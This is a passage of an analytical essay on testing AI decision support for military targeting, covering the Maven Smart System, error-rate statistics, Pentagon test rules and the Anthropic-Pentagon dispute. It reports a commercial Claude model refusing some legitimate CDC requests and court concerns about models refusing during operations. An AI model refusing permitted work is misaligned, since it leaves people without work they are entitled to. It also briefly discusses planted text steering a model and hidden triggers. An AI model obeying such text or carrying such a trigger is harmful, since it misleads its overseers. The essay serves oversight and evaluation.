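It probably overstates the software's advantage, though. The 97% is the score of the best tool from seven teams, and picking the best one afterwards makes the result look better. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, so mistakes like the wrong choice of sensor in the second experiment were less likely to appear. A plan counted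 as "viable" if it was workable and tactically sound, which doesn't show that the planners had identified the target correctly.

A smaller test compared the Brazilian Air Force's offline assistant with four analysts on ten questions. The assistant got eight right. Dantas and colleagues describe this as matching the human score, but it matched only the lowest-scoring analyst, and the other three got all ten right. The assistant took 7.1 minutes to give answers alone. When it also had to justify each answer, which an auditor would need, it took 20.3 minutes, not far below the analysts' average of 26.5. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%.

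### Whether these results apply to the Maven Smart System

Nearly all of these tests used general chatbots on invented problems, so the results may not apply to the Maven Smart System. Its model on the classified network has its own instructions, approved data, search tools and trained users, and nobody has reported it making decisions for a fictional country. Drinkall agrees that his results don't predict how a model adapted for military use would behave. Jensen and colleagues write that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently and needs its own evaluation.

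The objection is right about the numbers, and it would be a mistake to multiply Drinkall's rate of civilian strikes by the number of targets in Iran. But fitting a model to a task can also make it perform worse. In the Brazilian study, one small model got seven questions right when asked only for the answer and five when it also had to give reasons. A targeting assistant that has to give reasons might also do worse, although the two larger models in the study got eight right either way.

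No public test exists of the language model inside the Maven Smart System, so accepting the objection leaves no public evidence of how the model performs. Classified tests may well exist, and inspectors with the right clearance should ask to see them. The Pentagon could also publish the number of test folders, the failures of each type and the model version without revealing any targets.

Until then, the public studies are most useful as a list of failures that the classified tests should cover. Tests of summarising are probably the most relevant, because summarising is the best-documented use of Claude in Iran. The nuclear games are the least relevant, except as a warning that a model's behaviour can change over a long session.

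### Planted and contradictory material

Armies have long tried to deceive each other, so a model that reads intercepted messages, captured documents and open websites will read some material that an enemy planted for it. A test that uses only genuine material leaves out this normal condition of war.

Li and colleagues compared the effects of missing and contradictory information. They scored the tactical quality of each recommendation from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of the information missing, and 0.48 when conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced 40% of the information. The models tended to follow one version and ignore the conflict. This is particularly dangerous in a summary, because the reader may never learn that there was a second version.

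A language model also receives its instructions and its source material both as text. Words in one document can therefore affect what the model does with the others, as well as what it reports about that document. Tests need to cover this possibility, and the people who prepare the test material should be independent of those who built the assistant.

A good summary would report the conflict, name the sources on each side and leave the question open. Testers should also include many cases in which truthful witnesses contradict each other. Such cases are common, and a model that treated every disagreement as deception would overwhelm its users with warnings.

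### How many trials a low error rate needs

A model that summarises 100 folders without a serious mistake might be excellent, or the result might be luck. A model that makes a serious mistake in one folder in 50 on average still has about a 13% chance of making none in 100, if the mistakes are independent.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting one folder right is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting *n* independent folders right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%:

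(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
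|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

By this rule, a perfect score on all 136 WARBENCH scenarios would show only that the violation rate was below about 2.2%. Henley reports that the DASH team observed no hallucinations but doesn't say how many outputs the team checked, so readers can't calculate a rate. Even one serious error in 1,000 summaries isn't negligible. If a model had written a summary for each of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran, about 13 summaries would have been seriously wrong before any reviewer saw them.

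The trials also have to be independent. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but they treated the 151 scenarios as the unit of analysis because answers to the same scenario resemble one another. Similarly, running 30 folders 100 times each shows how consistent the model is on those 30 folders, but it does not provide 3,000 independent tests.

Rare cases need separate tests. If one folder in 50 involves a school or clinic that is easy to miss, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 such folders. Getting all 60 right shows only that the error rate on them is below about 5%, and these are the folders where an error does the most harm. Testers should therefore add many more of them and report the result separately. Planted material is harder to test for, because the rule applies only when failures occur at random, and an enemy will look for a weakness and use it repeatedly.

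Li and colleagues needed three to five hours to check and annotate each scenario. At that rate, preparing 3,000 folders would take 9,000 to 15,000 hours, or a year's work for five to eight analysts. That is affordable for a system whose contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion. Analysts could reuse most of the folders in later tests, provided nobody used them to train or adjust the model.

### When a test result stops applying

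The 3/*p* rule applies to one model under one set of conditions. When the conditions change, the confidence gained from earlier trials no longer holds, because those trials sampled the model's performance under the old conditions.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games and never won. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called the model passive. There were few games, and those with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But commanders often set deadlines, so a test without them would be a poor guide to how a model would behave on the first day of a war.

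Technical changes can also affect a model's performance. To run a model on a smaller computer, engineers can store its internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance with the law fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. A military command that moved an assistant from a data centre to a laptop in the field could therefore be using a much worse model under the same name. New instructions, a new set of records, reports in another language or a different supplier's model can also change the results.

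Repeating 3,000 trials after every small edit would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the hardest few hundred folders first, since a failure there makes the full test unnecessary. If the model gets 300 out of 300 right, testers can claim an error rate below about one in 100 on folders like those, but they must finish the remaining trials before claiming one in 1,000. Each published result should name the model version, its instructions, the records it could search, the languages and the time limits, so that an officer can check whether the current task falls within the tested conditions.

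## Testing the whole system before it is used

A language model that summarises thousands of test folders correctly can still mislead people when staff connect it to an outdated database and give its output to a tired officer. Testers therefore have to try the model together with the data, the other software and the people who will use it. These tests assess readiness, which means that a system has been shown to be fit for a stated use, with its users and under realistic conditions.

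The same software can be ready for one use and not for another. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Military Times that autonomous targeting is effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", which is much narrower than saying it works in general. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is adding supply chains and simulation to the Maven Smart System. An error in a supply forecast wastes money, and someone can correct it the next month. The same error rate could be unacceptable in text that a commander uses to identify a building.

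### What does not establish readiness

A technically mature system runs reliably and does what its developers designed it to do. For example, a mature search tool might consistently return the nine-year-old report on the invented warehouse within a second.

Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official must also grant it a separate security approval, called an "authority to operate", which mainly concerns the risk to the network and its data. According to Defense One, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called this approval a bottleneck in September 2026 and said that reaching it could take 18 months from the first announcement to industry. An officer who hears that a tool is "approved" may not realise that the approval was about security.

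In his May testimony, Stanley also offered wartime use as proof, citing 13,000 targets and more than 50,000 users, and concluded that "the question now is not whether it works". Those numbers show that the software keeps running under a heavy load, but they don't include a count of wrong targets.

Users can judge a drone more reliably than a tool that searches and summarizes reports. In a Pentagon competition for small attack drones, soldiers scored entries from 25 companies on ease of use and lethality, an official said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). A soldier can see whether a drone hit its target, but an analyst reading a fluent summary can't see a report that the search missed, and so may give top marks to a tool that often misleads. The Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy nevertheless makes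 usage a main measure of success for AI projects, alongside "mission impact", and uses both to decide which projects get money.

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, usually with data its developer chose. Even the Maven Smart System's new status as a program of record is mostly about its budget and management.

### The steps from first test to approval

Testing starts with developmental tests, which aim to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements (Defense Science Board, 2024). For the warehouse, developers might check that a search finds all four reports. The Department of Defense gives advice on this stage in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a later companion volume, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

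Operational tests come closer to measuring readiness. Testers have the kind of people who will use the system work with it in conditions like those of a war, and see whether they can do the job. In the warehouse case, an operational test would check whether an analyst at the end of a night shift notices that a food charity has moved in. Test agencies in the armed services run these tests. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets the policy and oversees the programmes on its list.

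The main rules for AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. Testers must evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system and its users. They must keep an independent set of test data that does not overlap with the training data and that the developers never see. This set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. The tests must also cover how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A test that properly followed these rules would probably reveal a reviewer's automation bias as well as the software's mistakes.

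US policy requires **legal review** of new weapons, but a decision support system like the Maven Smart System is not obviously a weapon, so the requirement may not apply to it. Military lawyers still advise on individual strikes. The 2026 defence act gave Congress more insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis, but Lawfare describes that provision as covering autonomous weapons.

Accreditation is a formal decision that a model is good enough for a particular purpose. The manual applies the term to the simulations used to test a system, not to the AI model inside it. Accrediting simulations is still useful, because a simulated town in which every military building is correctly labelled would make almost any targeting software look ready. For the AI model, the manual requires a "model card", a short document that sets out the model's intended uses, limits and test results.

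The final approval should name the use. An inspector would know what to check if the approval read "approved for summarising reports on fixed sites, provided the reviewer can open every source", but "approved for targeting" would cover nearly everything. The approval should also lapse when the system changes. Under the manual, the programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. New sensors, new data and a changed enemy are all reasons to reassess it. Testers must also support a way to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

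### Which rules reach the Maven Smart System

These AI test rules do not cover the language model. The scope of the manual concentrates on supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that developers use for vision models. It excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text, until test procedures for it mature. So the manual can apply to the software that draws a yellow box around a truck, but not to the software that explains what the warehouse is. (It does require test plans to allow for hallucinations, which suggests that its drafters knew what was coming.)

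The language model isn't exempt from all testing, because the parent rule, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers Pentagon systems generally. Testers could use it to examine the Maven Smart System as a whole, but they would have to devise their own methods for the language model. These rules may soon change. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promised to "reexamine and overhaul" its policies and manuals, so an inspector should first ask which version is in force.

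Congress has tried to fill part of the gap. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and test procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the provision, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the framework will cover models already in use.

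Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System to become a permanent programme by the end of September 2026, about nine months before the framework is due. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the framework's deadline as June 2027, and the Pentagon has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The team's leader is the chief digital and AI officer, whose office also took over the Maven Smart System. The officer would therefore set the standards for assessing one of the office's own flagship products, so the assessment might be well informed but would not be independent.

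The Pentagon can also waive some of its own rules. In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law, presumably including those in a department manual.

No public document shows that anyone has applied the AI test manual to the Maven Smart System. The system must have security approval to run on secret networks, soldiers have practised with it in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, and Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards. There may well be classified tests too, but there is no public report of an independent operational test of the whole system, with or without a language model.

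### Why parts that pass can fail together

Suppose the targeting pipeline has five steps. A vision model labels an object, ordinary software places it on the map, a search tool fetches the records, a language model summarises them, and an analyst decides what the site is. Suppose each step is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

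About 96 targets in every 1,000 would then contain at least one error, although the developer of each part could truthfully report a score of 98%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because several steps use the same data. In the extreme case, all five steps fail on the same 20 targets and the other 980 are correct. Fewer targets are wrong than if the errors were independent, but the 20 errors are much harder to notice because the label, the record, the summary and the analyst all agree.

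Shared data is most harmful when later steps are meant to check earlier ones. Reviewers who check a false description against the database it came from will all miss the error, however many there are.

The scores for individual parts may also be too high, because developers often test with clean input. In use, the search tool might receive misspelled place names, and the language model might receive badly translated reports. If this reduced each step's accuracy from 98% to 95%, all five steps would be right only 77% of the time. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures of a module or system may not match its performance in operations.

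In at least one other programme, the Pentagon has put parts of a system into service before testing the whole. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture* covers a set of linked tools for US Cyber Command. Nobody ran an operational test of the full architecture in the 2025 fiscal year, but its components continued to enter service after limited tests. A cyber system fails in different ways from a targeting system, but both depend on connections between parts that different teams built.

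A test of the whole pipeline could use real sites from past operations whose true use is now known. Some should be former military buildings that civilians had taken over but that the database still listed as military. Qualified staff would take each site from first detection to approval, with a normal workload and a time limit. Testers would count the wrong targets that staff approved and the valid ones they rejected. They should also cut off a data feed halfway through to see whether anyone notices.

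### What the public record shows

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. These results are for computer vision before Claude was added to the system, and they don't measure how often staff approved a wrong target.

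Some writers have misused these figures. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* presents them as Maven's accuracy in the Iran campaign and describes 60% as the share of generated targets without serious errors. It gives no good evidence for either claim. The software has probably improved since 2024. CSIS says it has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but doesn't cite a new accuracy rate, and no newer measurement appears to be public.

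Even in 2024, the comparison between Maven and analysts left out the most useful number, how well they did together. Analysts missed 16% of the tanks and Maven missed 40%, so if their misses were unrelated, at least one of them would have identified about 94%. An analyst who checked every image carefully could have approached that figure, while one who simply accepted Maven's labels would have identified only about 60%, well below the 84% that analysts achieved alone. A commander can't predict which of these results to expect from the software's score alone.

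Auditors have examined how the wider programme is run more than how accurate it is. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and forces of every service and ally. The Maven Smart System is now a core part of this plan. According to CSIS's summary of the findings, the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. Services were duplicating one another's work, rules restricted data sharing, and staff had limited awareness of lessons from earlier experiments. These problems make readiness harder to judge, because testers need a stated goal to test against, and they weaken the claim that the Pentagon learns quickly from experience. They do not show that the Maven Smart System gives bad advice.

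The Pentagon's inspector general has examined Maven at least twice. In the first report, in January 2022, the inspector general found that the programme had no formal process for documenting its acquisition metrics and procedures, according to Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds* (2022). The inspector general was concerned that this could hold back Maven's growth, but the programme grew anyway.

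The second report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is dated 10 February 2026, less than three weeks before the war. Its text and single recommendation are classified. On 29 June the inspector general opened the *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a review of unfinished AI recommendations that includes this one. Members of Congress with clearance could ask whether the recommendation concerned testing and whether the agency had acted on it before the first strikes.

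DOT&E would be the natural source for an independent account of the whole system. The contents list of its latest annual report, published in March 2026, has no entry for the Maven Smart System under department-wide or Army programmes, though it includes an older command system, the Global Command and Control System – Joint. The report covers a year that ended before the Maven Smart System became a program of record, so the omission may only reflect its status at the time. The next edition will be a better test of Feinberg's promise.

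### The test office after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions the law did not require and to cut its staff. He cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential" work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

Unit-by-unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, about half the original number. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, but each position now has to cover nearly four programmes, compared with about three before.

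Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes outside their expertise, and that the cuts raised the risk of forces receiving weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes, and the staff who gave these warnings had just lost most of their colleagues. But a specialist in armoured vehicles can't easily judge a language model, so the loss of expertise would matter for the Maven Smart System even if the workload were manageable.

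Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In an August letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), senators complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

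DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast-track route for new equipment, and some of the office's staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. An inspector should ask which acquisition route the Maven Smart System is on, since this may decide whether DOT&E must examine it.

DOT&E wants to remove the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from early versions already in service. This could expose a bad database connection while it is still easy to fix, but it could also leave testers relying on the contractor's own data. That risk is greater because the office has half its former staff.

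### The case for fielding early

Supporters of early fielding argue that people discover what they need only by using a system. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon's older programmes kept users away from developers and often delivered products that were already obsolete or solved the wrong problem. Maven instead placed engineers beside analysts. During the war in Iran, for example, planners found that they needed a 90-day picture of their munitions, Defense One reports. A test written beforehand could easily have missed that need.

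The usual timetable is also badly suited to software. In GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*, Stanley describes an acquisition system designed to build aircraft carriers in ten years, "not AI systems in six months". A force that spent 18 months approving a language model would receive an outdated product, because the models improve so quickly.

Hegseth also cites competition with rivals as a reason to move quickly. In his strategy, he tells the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In his testimony, Stanley cited estimates that China has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI. Those estimates are good evidence that China is a serious rival, but they don't show that a few weeks of testing would give it an advantage in targeting. A force also gains little from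 striking faster if it hits the wrong buildings.

The most persuasive argument against delay is that older methods are flawed. Stanley calls the traditional way "the most risky course of action". Analysts used to watch drone video for 16 hours a day, and planners relying on outdated maps bombed an embassy in Belgrade. If the Maven Smart System makes fewer mistakes than its predecessor, delaying it causes avoidable deaths, but nobody has published an error rate for either one.

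### The case for waiting

A command can learn from using a system only if someone notices the mistakes. An official had said that staff used AI for 85 strikes, but US Central Command couldn't tell Airwars whether a strike that had killed a civilian was one of them. If a command doesn't know which strikes involved the software, it can't compare their results with those of other strikes. People on the ground also suffer most of the harm when a command learns this way.

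Maven's history in Ukraine supports the arguments for both early use and prior testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that Maven's vision models had been trained on images from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. When staff used them to follow refugees after the Russian invasion of 2022, the models were of little use until developers added images of Ukraine. Early use exposed the fault and led to a remedy. But the task was to monitor refugees rather than select targets, and a test on a few hundred Ukrainian images would have exposed the same fault before the models were used in a war.

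Waiting also helps because faults are easier to fix before everyone depends on the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that programmes gain political supporters and that armed forces reorganise their work around the systems they have. It wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Certification at that stage would give buyers the most leverage, but it can't replace a test with users, because a supplier bidding for a contract has not yet connected its product to the military's data. Anthropic itself considers today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is another reason for caution, although the Maven Smart System only makes recommendations.

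### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of the old and new methods on the same target folders, some with planted errors. Suppose reviewers using the older method catch 80% of the errors. Testers would need about 200 faulty folders for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 90% at the usual 5% significance level. If one folder in five were faulty, each method would need 1,000 folders, for a total of 2,000 reviews. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 analysts. Preparing the folders would take much longer the first time, but testers could keep most of them secret and reuse them.

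A clear improvement would favour early fielding, as would a fall in errors from one software version to the next, recorded in logs that link each outcome to a version. Waiting would be better if reviewers missed more errors with the new system, if its accuracy fell sharply in a new region, or if the command kept no usable logs. The choice also depends on the possible harm. A mistaken supply forecast is usually reversible, so it makes sense to release a forecasting tool early and improve it in use. The case for testing first is much stronger for summaries that support strikes on buildings, because a mistake may be permanent and the person who made it may never hear of it.

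Commanders could also run the new system in parallel with the old one for a while, without letting it influence any strike, and compare the results. They would learn much of what they would from real use, at little risk to civilians, but not how reviewers behave when the software's advice can affect a strike. This approach fits GAO's December 2025 recommendation for repeated rounds of testing with continuous input from users.

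The same approach could meet the Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release. Software can run a stored set of folders through a new model quickly, and the comparison with analysts takes about a week if the folders are ready. Writing new folders for every release would take more than 30 days, so the Pentagon would have to build the collection beforehand. If a commander needed the new model sooner, an official could approve it for a few named uses and let the approval expire after 30 days unless the test results supported it.

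## Settling who may limit, change or replace the model

An approval that expires when the model changes works only if the armed force knows who can change the model. Three parties share control. The developer trains the model, the integrator connects it to data and tools, and the armed force runs the combined system and acts on its output. In the Maven Smart System, these were Anthropic, Palantir and the US military, until the Pentagon removed Claude during a war because of a dispute over limits on its use.

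### What each party can see, forbid and change

The best public evidence about these powers comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts the government mostly did not dispute. Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor. After that, the model doesn't learn or change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or read what users ask it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring software can't block anything.

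Anthropic's limits on military use were therefore only contract terms that Palantir and other platform partners had accepted. If a command had broken them, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else.

| Party | Can see | Can forbid | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and any feedback the military sends | Uses, by contract | The next version, through training |
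| Integrator | How it built the software (its view of classified use is not public) | An assistant's access to records and actions | Instructions, tools and screens |
| Armed force | Requests, answers and logs | Any use, by order | Which model runs, and when to replace it |

The developer influences the model mostly before delivery. Training shapes which requests a model refuses, what it leaves out of a summary and how it expresses uncertainty. The armed force can test the trained model, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers did with each new Claude model before approving it for use.

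### How the dispute developed

Anthropic's relations with the military were good at first. After the company's November 2024 partnership with Palantir, use of Claude spread through the defence and intelligence agencies, and Anthropic completed 18 months of vetting and received a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

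That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

By then the sides had another reason to distrust each other. US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, reportedly with Claude's help. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Anthropic asked Palantir how the military had used its model and that Palantir told the Pentagon about the question. Anthropic couldn't see what its model had done, so asking Palantir was the obvious way to find out. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, later wrote that the question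 made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection to Claude's use in the capture.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. (Government lawyers later conceded that the ban on contractors had no basis in law.)

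The war with Iran began the following day, so in its first weeks American staff used a model whose supplier the Pentagon had just called a security risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon's chief information officer first ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The second memo is almost identical to the first but no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The edit may reflect a ruling a week earlier, in which a judge suspended that label but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

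### The court cases

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label under that law, along with Trump's government-wide ban. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect.

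The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as it should. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found no retaliation against free speech. In the extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing any business, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks failed.

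Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word requires deceptive acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November, so the label under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

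A win for Anthropic would not put Claude back in the Maven Smart System, because even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier. The outcome matters more to other suppliers, who need to know what can happen to a company that refuses a contract term.

### Anthropic's reliability argument

Anthropic's objection to military use is much narrower than many accounts of the dispute suggest. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei argues that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the guardrails such weapons would need don't yet exist. He doesn't oppose them permanently and writes that they may prove critical to national defence, and he calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine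 vital.

The Maven Smart System falls outside this objection as long as a person approves each strike. Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses Anthropic supports. He objects to his other exception, mass domestic surveillance, mainly on civil liberties grounds. He notes that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

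The reliability argument is plausible, given how often models in public tests have missed legal limits or ignored conflicting reports. But Amodei gives no error rate and doesn't say how reliable a model would have to be. He was writing in February 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, so a claim about "today's" technology needs new test results for each generation.

The argument also raises a problem for systems that Anthropic does support. A model that makes too many mistakes to choose a target alone may make the same mistakes when it summarises the reports on the invented warehouse. Anthropic's position then depends on the reviewer catching those mistakes, but Anthropic can't see whether the reviewer has opened the reports or has time to do so.

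### The Pentagon's reply

Hegseth answered that the military must have access to the models for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic was seeking "veto power" over operations. Under this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on military force, and officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for staying within them. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to commit sabotage.

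The best example for the Pentagon's side comes from a December 2025 meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. If so, an officer whose base was under drone attack might have had to wait for a phone call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations apart from its usage terms, but an exception that requires a phone call could still be too slow.

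The Pentagon also feared that a model might refuse to work. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court was troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic's inability to access a deployed model only partly addresses this concern, because the company could train the next model to refuse. Refusals had already caused trouble in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody showed that the refusals were malicious.

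Ordinary refusals are easy to test for, but a deliberately hidden trigger is much harder to find. The judges made roughly this point at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". The same caution applies to every supplier's model, so replacing Claude with another model doesn't remove the risk.

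A more basic weakness of the Pentagon's position is that a model may not be able to handle a lawful use. US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include giving a language model a job it does badly. The developer often knows most about how its model fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes.

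The label may discourage other developers from giving similar warnings. Henderson wrote that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic chose that phrase as a litigant, but the practical concern is reasonable. A supplier that discovers its model omits dates from summaries should report it at once, but may hesitate if an official could treat the warning as hostility.

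The Pentagon's own conduct is also hard to reconcile with its claim of an urgent threat. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon was using Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, despite the ban. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the administration was still divided over the company.

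The military and the developer could each get most of what they want without a veto. A contract could require the developer to disclose in writing which uses its tests don't support. The military could still proceed with such a use if a named official signed the decision and gave reasons. Officials would keep control of operations, and an inspector could check whether they had known that the tests didn't support the use. A developer that objects to a use on moral grounds would still have to decline the contract.

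### The new suppliers

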